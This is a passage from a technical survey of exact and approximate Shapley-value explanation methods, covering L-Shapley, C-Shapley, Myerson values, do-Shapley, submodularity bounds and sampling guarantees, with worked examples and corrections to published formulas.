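The result for sigmoid networks with conditional scores and a dataset comes from Van den Broeck and colleagues. The polynomial-time results also hold for global scores, which Marzouk and colleagues define as averages of signed local scores. For interventional scores, these averages always sum to 0 across the inputs, so they are a poor measure of how strongly a model depends on each input. Averages of absolute scores would be more informative, but the results don't cover them.

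The conditional value function for a dataset shows why trees are easy for interventional scores and hard for conditional ones. Let $m_r(S)$ be 1 if row $r$ matches $x$ on all inputs in $S$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \frac{\sum_r m_r(S)\,f(r)}{\sum_r m_r(S)}.$$

The numerator alone would be easy to handle. If row $r$ differs from $x$ on $d$ inputs, then $m_r$ drops from 1 to 0 as soon as one of them joins the coalition, so each of the $d$ inputs has a Shapley value of $-1/d$ for that row. But the denominator, the number of matching rows, depends on every present input, including inputs that the tree never uses. The scores therefore can't be computed row by row or leaf by leaf. An interventional value instead divides by the total number of rows, which is the same for every coalition.

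Shapley values are easy to compute for averaged trees because averaging is linear, but a majority vote is not linear and can combine small trees into an arbitrarily complicated logical formula. Marzouk and colleagues prove this with formulas made of $m$ clauses, such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$", all of which must be true. For each clause, they build a small tree that votes 1 if the clause is true and an extra input $y$ equals 1. They also add $m-1$ trees that always vote 0. A majority of the $2m-1$ trees is $m$ votes, so the ensemble outputs 1 only if $y = 1$ and every clause is true.

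Suppose the input to be explained is all ones and the baseline is all zeros. Each coalition sets its members to 1 and the other inputs to 0, so the coalitions cover every possible assignment to the formula's variables. The score of $y$ is positive if at least one assignment makes the formula true and 0 otherwise, so deciding whether it is positive is NP-hard. For a boosted classifier, exact interventional scores are therefore easy to compute for the log-odds, which are a sum over trees, but not for the final yes-or-no decision. *Additive Models Explained* finds a similar difference between regression and classification for additive models, and SHAP is the only kind of explanation it studies that shows this difference.

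It is hard to decide whether a given voter in a weighted majority vote can ever change the outcome. Marzouk and colleagues construct a sigmoid network that imitates such a vote, so that an input's baseline score exceeds a known threshold if and only if the corresponding voter can change the outcome. Baseline scores are therefore hard to compute exactly for neural networks, even though they involve no averaging over data.

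Exact scores are easier to compute for some restricted networks. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* studies binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Computing exact interventional scores for these networks takes polynomial time if the width (the number of neurons per layer) is fixed, but remains hard if only the number of layers is fixed. A neuron in a binarized network switches on when enough of its inputs match its weights, so an algorithm that reads the inputs one at a time can keep one count of matches for each neuron in the first layer. With 100 inputs and three such neurons, there are at most $101^3$ combinations of counts, or about a million. If each neuron needs only five matches to switch on, the counts can stop at 5, which leaves at most $6^3 = 216$ combinations for any number of inputs.

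## Inputs that interact only with their neighbours

The exact methods for trees, circuits and automata don't help with an ordinary neural network that classifies texts or images. But its inputs have positions, and a word usually changes the meaning of nearby words more than that of distant ones. In *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, Chen and colleagues use this local structure to approximate Shapley values with a number of model evaluations proportional to the number of inputs.

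The inputs can be represented as nodes of a graph, with edges between inputs that interact directly. Words form a line, with each word connected to the one before it and the one after it. Pixels form a grid, with each pixel connected to the four around it. The distance between two inputs is the number of edges on the shortest path between them, and the neighbourhood $N_k(i)$ contains $i$ and every input within distance $k$ of it.

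### L-Shapley and C-Shapley

L-Shapley (L for "local") of order $k$ is the Shapley value of $i$ in a smaller game, whose only players are the $m$ inputs in $N_k(i)$:

$$\phi_i^{L} = \sum_{S \subseteq N_k(i) \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-1-|S|)!}{m!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right].$$

All inputs outside the neighbourhood stay absent. On a line, $m = 2k+1$ for a word away from the ends, so its neighbourhood has $2^{2k+1}$ coalitions. Half of these also lie in the previous word's neighbourhood, so scoring all $n$ words takes about $2^{2k}n$ evaluations. For 100 words and $k = 2$, that is 1,600, compared with about $10^{30}$ for exact Shapley values. The number of evaluations rises faster with $k$ on a grid, where a pixel has 12 others within distance 2, so its neighbourhood has $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ coalitions.

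C-Shapley (C for "connected") uses only coalitions $U$ in the neighbourhood that contain $i$ and form one connected piece:

$$\phi_i^{C} = \sum_{U} \frac{2}{(|U|+2)(|U|+1)|U|} \left[ v(U) - v(U \setminus \{i\}) \right].$$

On a line, $(k+1)^2$ such stretches contain a given word, so scoring all $n$ words takes about $(k+1)^2 n$ evaluations. For 100 words, this is 900 evaluations at $k = 2$ and 3,600 at $k = 5$. L-Shapley would take 102,400 at $k = 5$.

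In the review sentence "It is not heartwarming or entertaining", the neighbours of "not" at $k = 2$ are "It", "is", "heartwarming" and "or". L-Shapley measures what "not" adds to each of the 16 coalitions of these four words. C-Shapley uses only the nine unbroken stretches that contain "not", from "not" alone to "It is not heartwarming or". It therefore leaves out fragments such as "It not heartwarming", which L-Shapley includes. Chen and colleagues argue that such a fragment rarely occurs in real text, and that "not" probably adds about as much to it as to "heartwarming" alone. Neither method considers "entertaining", which is three words away. Including it requires raising $k$ to 3, which gives 32 coalitions for L-Shapley and 12 stretches for C-Shapley.

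### The Myerson value

The weights in C-Shapley come from a 1977 idea of the economist Roger Myerson. As *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) describes it, players can cooperate only if they have a direct link or a chain of links through other members of their coalition. A disconnected coalition is then worth the sum of its connected parts:

$$v^G(S) = \sum_{T} v(T),$$

where $T$ runs over the connected parts of $S$, and $v(\emptyset) = 0$. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of $v^G$. If every player has a link to every other, no coalition is disconnected and the two values are the same.

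In a random joining order, input $i$ completes the connected piece $U$ exactly when the rest of $U$ has already joined and the $l$ inputs adjacent to $U$ have not. The probability of this is

$$\frac{(|U|-1)!\,l!}{(|U|+l)!},$$

which is the weight of a tree leaf in TreeSHAP with $a = |U|$ and $b = l$. A stretch in the middle of a line has two adjacent words, and setting $l = 2$ gives the C-Shapley weight.

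At the end of a line, $l$ is smaller. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GStarX*, point out that the published formula is therefore wrong there. For the first of three words, the three stretches should have weights of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, but the formula gives 1/3, 1/12 and 1/30. It is also wrong on a grid, where a single pixel has four neighbours and should have a weight of 1/5 instead of 1/3. (The general formula that Zhang and colleagues print has $l$ in place of $l!$, which makes no difference for one or two neighbours but does for four.)

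The limit on distance causes the same problem, because it cuts the line at both ends of the neighbourhood. In the five-word neighbourhood of "not", the published weights of the nine stretches sum to 9/14, so a word that added the same amount to every coalition would get about 64% of its Shapley value. Treating the neighbourhood as the whole graph and counting $l$ within it makes the weights sum to 1.

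Even with correct weights, the Myerson value differs from the Shapley value when non-adjacent inputs interact. Suppose "not" and "entertaining" have a joint effect of 12 units, whether or not the words between them are present. The Shapley value gives each of them 6. Under the Myerson value, the effect counts only when "heartwarming" and "or" are present to connect them, so all four words score 3. L-Shapley of order 2 gives all four words 0, because it drops every interaction that includes a word outside the neighbourhood of the word being scored. If $a_T$ is the interaction among the inputs in $T$, the error of L-Shapley is exactly the sum of $a_T/|T|$ over the dropped interactions.

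### The error bounds

Chen and colleagues bound the error for a conditional value function, the expected log-probability of the model's output $Y$ when only the inputs in $S$ are known:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log P(Y \mid x_S) \mid x\right].$$

They measure dependence by absolute mutual information,

$$I_a(X;Z) = \mathbb{E}\left|\log \frac{P(X,Z)}{P(X)P(Z)}\right|,$$

which is 0 exactly when $X$ and $Z$ are independent, and otherwise at least as large as ordinary mutual information. The conditional version has every probability conditioned on further variables.

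The theorem for L-Shapley requires a set $A$ within $N_k(i)$ that contains $i$ and shields it from everything outside. For every subset $U$ of the other inputs in $A$, and every set $V$ of inputs outside $A$,

$$I_a(X_i; X_V \mid X_U) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad I_a(X_i; X_V \mid X_U, Y) \le \varepsilon.$$

L-Shapley's error, averaged over examples, is then at most $4\varepsilon$. C-Shapley's average error is at most $6\varepsilon$ if similar inequalities hold between $i$ and any inputs that a gap separates from the connected piece containing $i$.

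The proof groups the coalitions of the full game by which members of $A$ they contain. A random order of all the inputs also puts the members of $A$ in random order, so each group's total Shapley weight is the weight of the corresponding coalition in the smaller game. The error is therefore an average of differences between what $i$ adds to $U$ and what it adds to $U$ together with some distant inputs $V$. Each difference equals

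$$\log \frac{P(x_i, x_V \mid x_U, Y)}{P(x_i \mid x_U, Y)\,P(x_V \mid x_U, Y)} - \log \frac{P(x_i, x_V \mid x_U)}{P(x_i \mid x_U)\,P(x_V \mid x_U)},$$

averaged over $Y$. The expected size of each logarithm is at most $\varepsilon$, which gives a bound of $2\varepsilon$ when $A$ is the whole neighbourhood. If $A$ is smaller, both the full game and the game on $N_k(i)$ are within $2\varepsilon$ of the game on $A$, hence $4\varepsilon$. Dropping the disconnected coalitions adds another $2\varepsilon$.

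This last step holds only with the corrected weights. Suppose all the words are independent and the output depends only on "not". Then $\varepsilon = 0$, but the published C-Shapley formula of order 2 gives "not" 9/14 of its Shapley value.

The Markov property, which many sequences have, is also not enough to satisfy the condition. It makes an input independent of distant inputs once its neighbours are known, but $U$ can be any subset of the neighbours, including the empty set, so the input must also be nearly independent of distant inputs when none of its neighbours are known. Suppose three words in a row always carry the same bit, which determines the output. Given the middle word, the outer two are independent. Each word's Shapley value is 1/3 of a bit, but L-Shapley of order 1 gives the outer words 1/2 each, because it ignores the possibility that the word at the far end is already present.

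Long texts also need a very small $\varepsilon$. If a two-class model is undecided without the text and certain with it, the words' scores add up to 0.69 units of log-probability. In a review of 326 words, the average score is then about 0.002, so a bound of $4\varepsilon$ is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is well below 0.0005.

### Tests on text and images

In their experiments, Chen and colleagues replaced absent words with padding and absent pixels with the average pixel strength. This is a baseline value function, which the theorems do not cover. For this function, it matters whether the model combines distant inputs, not whether those inputs are dependent in the data.

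In the experiments, every method was allowed four model evaluations per input. That was enough for L-Shapley of order 1, where each word has only its two immediate neighbours. The C-Shapley runs evaluated every stretch of up to four words, or every square patch of up to 4 × 4 pixels, and estimated the scores by regression instead of using the formula. The comparison methods included LIME, the regression-based KernelSHAP and the sampling of random joining orders. The experiments masked the highest-scoring inputs and measured how far the log-odds of the predicted class fell, using up to about 1,000 test examples per dataset.

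| Data | Model | Average number of inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | Convolutional network on words | 326 | L-Shapley best; C-Shapley, LIME and KernelSHAP slightly behind |
| AG news articles | Convolutional network on characters | 43 words | L-Shapley and C-Shapley ahead of the rest |
| Yahoo! Answers | LSTM | 108 | C-Shapley far ahead, then LIME; L-Shapley, KernelSHAP and sampling poor |
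| Digits 3 and 8 (MNIST) | Convolutional network | 784 | C-Shapley best |
| Deer and horses (CIFAR10) | Convolutional network | 1,024 | C-Shapley best |

Chen and colleagues suspect that the LSTM, which reads a text in sequence and keeps a memory of what it has read, picked up phrases too long for L-Shapley of order 1 to capture. They did not run L-Shapley on the images because it would have taken nearly 16,000 evaluations.

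The limit of four evaluations per input favours local methods, because it allows only about four random joining orders, which makes the sampled scores very noisy. The test also measures the effect of masking, so a good result doesn't show that the scores are close to the exact Shapley values.

Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, gave sampling a larger budget. They explained an LSTM, a convolutional network and BERT, an early transformer, on film reviews from IMDB and from a second collection, SST. For each method they deleted the top-scoring fifth of the words and measured the average fall in the predicted class's probability:

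| Method | LSTM, SST | CNN, SST | BERT, SST | LSTM, IMDB | CNN, IMDB | BERT, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Shapley | 0.431 | 0.425 | 0.435 | 0.637 | 0.623 | 0.347 |
| C-Shapley | 0.423 | 0.415 | 0.410 | 0.629 | 0.613 | 0.331 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.441 | 0.434 | 0.464 | 0.630 | 0.598 | 0.335 |
| Sampling, 100 samples | 0.450 | 0.487 | 0.462 | 0.757 | 0.707 | 0.355 |

L-Shapley beat C-Shapley in all six cases, including the LSTMs, so the earlier advantage of C-Shapley on Yahoo! Answers does not seem to be general. Sampling beat both in every case, though it needed far more evaluations. On SST even leave-one-out did better than the two local methods. Chen, Zheng and Ji suspect that leave-one-out suits this kind of test, which also works by removing words.

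### Locality in transformers

In a transformer, any word can affect any other within a single layer, so the architecture doesn't guarantee that interactions are local. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the effect of masking two words together differs from the sum of the effects of masking each one alone. In GPT-2 and BERT, this interaction steadily weakened as the words got further apart, and as they got further from the word the model was predicting. Vision transformers showed the same trend for pixels.

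This supports only the claim that interactions tend to be local. The longest texts had 50 tokens (words or parts of words). A text of that length has 1,225 pairs of tokens, of which 1,128 are more than two positions apart, so their interactions could add up to a large error even if each is weak. Singhvi and colleagues also masked pairs only in otherwise complete texts, whereas a Shapley value depends on interactions in coalitions of every size.

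Among pairs of words equally far apart in a sentence, those closer in its grammatical structure interacted more strongly, especially in BERT, so a graph based on grammar could be better than a line. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a positive review that contains "good-natured and not a bad way to spend an hour". In their parse, "not" connects to "good" only through "bad". A score based on this graph ignores the coalition containing only "not" and "good", because including it would wrongly lower the score of "good". *SyntaxShap* (2024) also uses syntax, to explain generated text. In its tests, sentence length made little difference between 5 and 15 tokens, but on one of the datasets the explanations were slightly less faithful for sentences with more complex syntax.

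*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) uses a sliding window instead. It computes Shapley values among the $w$ inputs in each window and averages each input's scores over the windows that contain it. Unlike L-Shapley, it keeps everything outside the window present. With a window of three words, "not" and "entertaining" would each get the full 12 units of their joint effect, whereas L-Shapley of order 2 gives them nothing. The scores therefore need not sum to the right total, and they can differ between inputs with identical roles. With $w = 1$, the scores are leave-one-out values.

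For ten inputs and $w = 3$, this takes at most 64 calls to the model instead of 1,024. Naudot and colleagues tried it on GPT-4.1 mini, which had to name a disease from a list of 4 to 10 symptoms. The method agreed with the full Shapley values more steadily than leave-one-out did. But there is no special reason to expect neighbouring symptoms in a list to interact, so the test provides little evidence about whether interactions in ordinary text are mostly between neighbours.

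### Graph networks

For graph neural networks, which classify molecules or social networks, the graph is part of the data. Each layer passes information one step along the edges, so earlier explanation methods for a network with $L$ layers ignored nodes more than $L$ steps from the one they scored. Zhang and colleagues object that this saves no computation once $L$ exceeds the width of the graph. The cutoff is also inexact, because two nodes up to $2L$ steps apart can interact at a node halfway between them.

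Zhang and colleagues score nodes with the Hamiache-Navarro value from game theory instead of the Myerson value, which they criticise for its fairness axiom. Under this axiom, removing an edge must change the scores of both its ends equally, even if one end has many other connections and the other has none. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) keeps the Myerson value and extends it to interactions. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) fits a tensor network to the graph and can target either Shapley or Myerson values.

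*Local Shapley* applies the same idea to valuing training examples. Its local scores had correlations of 0.52 to 0.84 with the full values, so restricting the neighbourhood can change individual scores considerably.

### Exact scores from a causal graph

Do-Shapley values use a causal value function, where $v(S)$ is the expected outcome after an intervention that sets the inputs in $S$. A causal graph can reduce the work of computing them exactly. Suppose parental wealth affects education, education affects income, and only income directly affects whether someone repays a loan. Once an intervention sets income, also setting education or wealth does not change the expected outcome. The eight coalitions therefore have only four different values: one for no intervention, one for wealth alone, one for education with or without wealth, and one for every coalition that contains income.

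*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of inputs irreducible if each member has a path of arrows to the outcome that avoids the other members. Removing the members without such a path from any coalition leaves an irreducible set with the same value, so the algorithm stores that value and reuses it for every coalition that reduces to the same set. It still has to go through the coalitions one by one, or sample them.

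Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, avoid this. For each irreducible set, they also find the largest coalition with the same value, by adding every input whose paths to the outcome it blocks. All coalitions between the smallest and the largest share that value, and a short formula gives their combined Shapley weight. To find these groups, the algorithm starts with all the inputs and removes unblocked members one at a time, which leads from the largest coalition of one group to that of another. With $n$ inputs, $e$ arrows, $r$ irreducible sets and a time $T$ per evaluation, the running time is proportional to

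$$r\,(n + e + T).$$

How much computation this saves depends on the graph. Thirty inputs in a single causal chain have 31 different coalition values, counting the empty coalition's. If all thirty act directly on the outcome, none blocks another, and there are $2^{30}$ different values, about a billion. Witter and colleagues learned causal graphs for 156 tabular datasets and found that the number of different values, $r$, was often well below $2^n$.

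When $r$ is too large, the same approach gives an estimator that never evaluates the same group twice. Its error was up to several orders of magnitude smaller than that of general-purpose estimators with the same number of evaluations, and only rounding error remained after $r$ evaluations.

Unmeasured common causes can also make the effect of an intervention impossible to determine from the data, even if the graph is known. With the earlier method, an analyst had to check whether the effect could be determined for every irreducible set, and might discover late in the calculation that one could not. Witter and colleagues prove that checking the $n$ interventions on single inputs is enough.

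Their experiments assumed the learned graphs were correct, so they measured the error of the calculation but not the error that a wrong arrow in the graph would cause.

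## Submodularity and approximate conditional independence

Locality and causal graphs limit which inputs interact. One can also assume a direction for the interactions. If inputs mostly duplicate one another, each adds less when more of the others are present, so one or two of its marginal contributions bound all the rest.

### Diminishing returns

A value function is submodular if, for all coalitions $S \subseteq T$ and every input $i$ outside $T$,

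$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \;\ge\; v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T).$$

A value function is supermodular if the submodularity inequality always goes the other way. The expression "1 OR 1" gives a submodular value function, and $10AB + 4C$ gives a supermodular one.

In a submodular game, an input adds most to the empty coalition and least to the coalition of all the others. As Catav and colleagues point out, its MCI (the largest contribution it makes to any coalition) is therefore its solo value. For 50 genes, this means training 50 models instead of about $10^{15}$. The Shapley value is an average of the contributions, so it lies between the two extremes:

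$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) \;\le\; \phi_i \;\le\; v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset).$$

Computing these bounds for all 50 inputs takes 102 coalition values. In a supermodular game, the upper and lower bounds swap, and MCI equals the leave-one-out value.

The interval can be wide. If an informative input has an exact copy, its leave-one-out value is 0, so the interval runs from 0 to the solo value. Lupia, Mendicelli and colleagues (2017), in *Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems*, narrow it for a game in which the players are researchers at an Italian university. In a national assessment, each researcher could submit up to two publications, and each publication counted for only one of its authors. A coalition is worth the best total score its members can reach. A new member adds less if co-authors in the coalition are already using the joint papers. (Lupia and colleagues call the game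 supermodular, but the inequality they rely on is the submodular one.)

For every set $P$ of a researcher's co-authors, they compute what the researcher adds to $P$ alone and what the researcher adds to $P$ together with everyone who is not a co-author. Because of diminishing returns, the first number is an upper bound and the second a lower bound on what the researcher adds to any coalition that contains exactly those co-authors. Averaging the upper bounds and the lower bounds separately with the Shapley weights gives bounds on the researcher's score, and the work grows exponentially only with the number of co-authors. Combined with ways of splitting the game into smaller ones, this method gave exact scores for most of the university's thousands of researchers.

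The upper bound is the L-Shapley value of order 1 on the co-authorship graph. L-Shapley therefore never underestimates the Shapley value in a submodular game, but it can overestimate it. In the earlier example of three words that carry the same bit, it gave the outer words 1/2 instead of 1/3.

### Synergy among a few inputs

The exclusive OR function violates submodularity because each input adds no information about the output on its own, but adds 1 bit when the other input is already known. Catav and colleagues therefore propose a weaker condition for cases like genetics, where two to four genes may act together but larger synergies seem unlikely.

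Their condition, soft $k$-size submodularity, concerns coalitions with more than $k$ members. Any such coalition $T$ must contain a coalition $S$ of at most $k$ members to which input $i$ adds at least as much as it adds to $T$. A search for the largest contribution can then skip every coalition with more than $k$ members:

$$\text{MCI}_i = \max_{|S| \le k} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right].$$

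There are roughly $n^k$ such coalitions for each of the $n$ inputs, so the running time grows like $n^{k+1}$. The exclusive OR of two inputs needs $k = 1$. With three inputs it needs $k = 2$, because each input adds something only when the other two are present. For 50 genes, $k = 1$ means training 1,276 models and $k = 3$ means training 251,176. For all 17,814 genes in the breast-cancer data, even $k = 1$ would mean training about 159 million models.

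This condition differs from the limit on how many inputs can interact, which made Shapley values easy to compute in an earlier section. Fifty copies of one informative input have interactions of every order up to 50, because the terms of each order correct for overcounting in the orders below. Their value function is still submodular, so computing their MCI takes one model per input.

An analyst who doesn't know $k$ can sometimes tell when to stop. If $v$ never falls when an input joins, every coalition with at least $k$ members is worth at least as much as the worst coalition of size $k$, and no coalition is worth more than $v(N)$. An input therefore cannot add more to such a coalition than

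$$v(N) - \min_{|S| = k} v(S).$$

Once an input's contribution reaches this bound, no larger coalition can give a greater one. In the exclusive OR, each input adds 1 bit to its partner and $v(N)$ is 1 bit, so the search ends at $k = 1$. For $f_1$ in the earlier example, $f_1 \text{ AND } (f_2 \text{ OR } f_3)$, the largest contribution at $k = 1$ is 0.66 bits and the bound is 0.91 bits, so the search must continue.

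### Mutual information with a target

Whether returns diminish depends on how the inputs relate to one another and to the outcome. Cheng and colleagues analyze this for the problem of choosing a few modalities (groups of inputs, such as the readings of one traffic sensor) to predict a target $Y$. They define the value of a coalition $S$ of modalities as its mutual information with the target, $I(S;Y)$.

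All their results on scores follow from one identity. The information that an input $X$ carries about $S$ and $Y$ together is the same whether we count $S$ first or $Y$ first:

$$I(X;S) + I(X;Y \mid S) = I(X;Y) + I(X;S \mid Y).$$

Rearranging gives the marginal contribution of $X$ to $S$:

$$I(X;Y \mid S) = I(X;Y) + I(X;S \mid Y) - I(X;S).$$

The right-hand side is the solo value plus a synergy term minus a redundancy term. In the exclusive OR, the three terms are 0, 1 and 0 bits. If $X$ and $S$ are both copies of a fair coin flip $Y$, they are 1, 0 and 1 bits.

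Neither the synergy term nor the redundancy term can shrink when $S$ grows. If the inputs are independent given $Y$, the synergy term is always 0, so the game is submodular. If the inputs are independent without conditioning on $Y$, the redundancy term is always 0, so the game is supermodular. The AND-OR example has independent inputs, which is why each input added most when all the others were present.

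Exact independence is rare, so Cheng and colleagues allow a small violation $\varepsilon$. Their first assumption is that

$$I(S;S' \mid Y) \le \varepsilon$$

for every pair of disjoint coalitions $S$ and $S'$. The synergy term is then at most $\varepsilon$. An input can add at most $\varepsilon$ more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it, and

$$I(X;Y) \le \text{MCI}_X \le I(X;Y) + \varepsilon.$$

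The lower bound holds without any assumption. If the solo values of two inputs differ by more than $\varepsilon$, the input with the larger solo value also has the larger MCI.

For the Shapley value, averaging the identity over coalitions with the Shapley weights gives

$$\phi_X = I(X;Y) + \overline{I(X;S \mid Y)} - \overline{I(X;S)},$$

where the bars stand for these averages. Independence given $Y$ limits the first average but not the second. Cheng and colleagues therefore add a second assumption, that $I(S;S') \le \varepsilon$ for all disjoint coalitions. With both assumptions, the Shapley value is within $\varepsilon$ of the solo value.

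### How restrictive the two assumptions are

Let $X_1 = X_2 = Y$, where $Y$ is a fair coin flip. Both inputs are fixed given $Y$, so they are exactly conditionally independent given $Y$. Each input has a solo value and an MCI of 1 bit, but its Shapley value is 1/2 bit. With ten copies, the Shapley value falls to 1/10 bit. The first assumption therefore allows complete redundancy, and the Shapley result depends entirely on the second assumption.

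For a binary target, the two assumptions can hold exactly only if at most one input is informative. Let $p$ be the probability that $Y = 1$, with $0 < p < 1$. Take any event $A$ that depends only on $X_1$ and any event $B$ that depends only on $X_2$, and write $a_y$ and $b_y$ for their probabilities given $Y = y$. Independence given $Y$ implies that

$$P(A \cap B) = p\,a_1 b_1 + (1-p)\,a_0 b_0.$$

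Subtracting $P(A)P(B) = (p\,a_1 + (1-p)a_0)(p\,b_1 + (1-p)b_0)$ leaves

$$P(A \cap B) - P(A)P(B) = p(1-p)(a_1 - a_0)(b_1 - b_0).$$

If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are also independent without conditioning, this is 0 for every choice of $A$ and $B$. If $X_1$ is informative, then $a_1 \ne a_0$ for some $A$, so $b_1 = b_0$ for every $B$. This means that $X_2$ is independent of $Y$ and, by the identity, adds nothing to any coalition.

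Two inputs that measure the same binary target must agree more often than chance, so they cannot be independent. Inputs can be independent when the target has more classes. For example, if the four classes of $Y$ are the possible outcomes of two independent coin flips, and each flip is an input, then both assumptions hold exactly and each input scores 1 bit.

When $\varepsilon$ is small but positive, a binary target can have several informative inputs, but they must be weak. Suppose each of two inputs matches $Y$ 90% of the time, with independent errors. Each has a solo value of 0.53 bits, and they share 0.32 bits, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least 0.32. With $\varepsilon = 0.32$, the theorem bounds each input's Shapley value between 0.21 and 0.85 bits, and the actual value is 0.37.

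Cheng and colleagues estimated the dependence in three datasets. Patch-MNIST cuits images of handwritten digits into patches and treats each patch as a modality. PEMS-SF contains traffic readings from the San Francisco Bay Area, and the task is to identify the day of the week from them. CMU-MOSI contains facial and vocal measurements from short videos, and the target is positive, neutral or negative sentiment. The last column gives the most information any coalition can carry about the target, assuming the estimates are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

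| Dataset | Mean dependence between modalities | Mean dependence given $Y$ | Most a coalition can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-MNIST | 2.187 | 0.078 | 2.30 |
| PEMS-SF | 0.626 | 0.223 | 1.95 |
| CMU-MOSI | 0.064 | 0.069 | 1.10 |

They conclude that the modalities should be approximately independent given $Y$. The numbers are encouraging for MCI on Patch-MNIST, but the bound for Shapley values there is too loose to be useful, because it allows an error of up to 2.187 when the score itself cannot exceed 2.30.

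The estimates are also averages, while the theorems require the maximum over all pairs of disjoint coalitions. Even when we know the digit, neighbouring patches are surely more dependent than distant ones, because a pen stroke that leaves one patch enters the next. Large coalitions also share more information than single patches do. If each of the other 48 patches added 0.078 nats to what they jointly reveal about one patch, the total would be 3.7 nats.

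The Patch-MNIST averages in the table also imply that the typical modality carries at least 2.1 of the 2.3 nats about the digit. This follows from the identity, which gives $I(X;Y) \ge I(X;S) - I(X;S \mid Y)$ because a marginal contribution cannot be negative. A single patch, especially a blank corner, can't carry that much information, so either the estimates used large groups of patches or they are inaccurate.

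Efficiency gives a simpler way to check whether solo values approximate Shapley values, without estimating dependence. Shapley values sum to $v(N)$, so if each is within $\varepsilon$ of its solo value, the solo values sum to at most $v(N) + n\varepsilon$. In the PEMS-SF experiments, almost any one of the 45 sensors alone brought the training loss close to its minimum, so the solo values were close to 1.95. The 45 Shapley values sum to at most 1.95, so they average no more than 0.043, and the solo values would overstate them about 45-fold on average.

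Cheng and colleagues consider independence given $Y$ more plausible for modalities than for single features, where it amounts to the naive Bayes assumption. It may therefore not hold when the features being scored are the columns of an ordinary table.

### Selecting inputs

Submodularity first became popular as a tool for choosing a good subset rather than for scoring. The greedy algorithm starts with nothing and keeps adding whichever input currently contributes most. For a submodular value function that never falls when inputs join, a 1978 theorem by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher guarantees that $q$ greedy choices reach at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the value of the best coalition of size $q$. Cheng and colleagues extend this to approximate independence given $Y$:

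$$I(S_{\text{greedy}};Y) \ge \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right) \max_{|S| \le q} I(S;Y) - q\varepsilon.$$

Even if $\varepsilon$ were as low as the mean of 0.078 on Patch-MNIST, this guarantee would be vacuous for 19 or more patches, because $19 \cdot 0.078$ exceeds 63% of 2.30.

They compared the greedy algorithm with a ranking by MCI. They relied on their theorem to compute MCI, so in practice they ranked modalities by solo value. The experiments therefore test how well solo values work for choosing modalities, but do not show how close those values were to the true MCI scores.

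| Data | Greedy selection | Ranking by solo value |
|---|---|---|
| Digits in 9 patches | matched the best possible choice | equally good |
| Digits in 49 patches | near-maximal value with 7 patches | slightly worse below 15 patches |
| Traffic, 45 sensors | best test accuracy for small selections | worse than random choice |
| Sentiment, 25 modalities | better than random choice | better than random choice |

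On the digits, the ranking picked patches near the centre, which are each informative but contain overlapping information. The greedy algorithm spread its choices over the image. Redundancy probably explains the poor result on traffic too, although the test accuracies were noisy with only 200 training days. MCI gives an input and its copy the same score by design, which is a drawback for anyone who has to pay for each sensor.

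The ranking does take less computation. Choosing 7 of 49 patches means evaluating 49 coalitions for the ranking and 322 for the greedy algorithm.

### The same independence with another value function

Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that conditional Shapley values can be NP-hard to compute for naive Bayes data, such as symptoms that are independent given a disease. In this section, the same kind of independence makes a score easy to compute. The two results are compatible because they concern different value functions and different scores.

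In the hard case, $v(S)$ is the probability of the disease for one particular patient, and a symptom can contribute more to this probability when other symptoms are already known. In the earlier example, the disease became likely once the numbers for the known symptoms summed to more than 5. The symptom numbered 4 therefore adds almost nothing to the empty coalition, but nearly 1 to the coalition containing only symptom 2. Independence given the disease guarantees diminishing returns only for mutual information, which is an average over all patients.

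Even for mutual information, independence given $Y$ gives the exact MCI but only an interval for the Shapley value. The redundancy term still has to be averaged over exponentially many coalitions, so a specific value within that interval has to be estimated.

### Relative error from random joining orders

Estimates from random joining orders have much better guarantees when returns consistently diminish or consistently grow. Without this structure, no polynomial number of queries can guarantee any relative accuracy, because one hidden coalition may account for the whole score. Liben-Nowell and colleagues show that this cannot happen in a supermodular game that is also monotone, meaning that $v$ never falls when a player joins.

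Let $C$ be the contribution of player $i$ in a random joining order, so that its average is $\phi_i$. In a supermodular game, $C$ takes its largest value $M$ whenever $i$ joins last, which happens in a fraction $1/n$ of the orders. Since $C$ is never negative, $\phi_i \ge M/n$, and so $M \le n\phi_i$. The average of $C^2$ is at most $M\phi_i \le n\phi_i^2$, so the variance of $C$ is at most $(n-1)\phi_i^2$. Chebyshev's inequality then shows that

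$$\frac{4n(n-1)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

random orders are enough to estimate every score to within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$, with a probability of at least 3/4. (Liben-Nowell and colleagues later reported an error in their original proof and referred readers to a 2015 thesis by Sasan Maleki for a correct one.)

The argument also applies to monotone submodular games, where $i$ contributes most when it joins first. It shows that in either kind of game MCI is at most $n$ times the Shapley value. A set of $n$ exact copies of $Y$ reaches this limit, since each copy has an MCI of 1 bit and a Shapley value of $1/n$ bit.

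Chan, Kuang and Xue (2024), in *Game-Theoretically Secure Distributed Protocols for Fair Allocation in Coalitional Games*, reduce the number of orders. Their subject is how players who distrust one another can generate the random orders together, but they also improve the basic bound by replacing Chebyshev's inequality with a Chernoff bound. If $\Gamma$ is the largest ratio of any player's maximum contribution to its Shapley value, then

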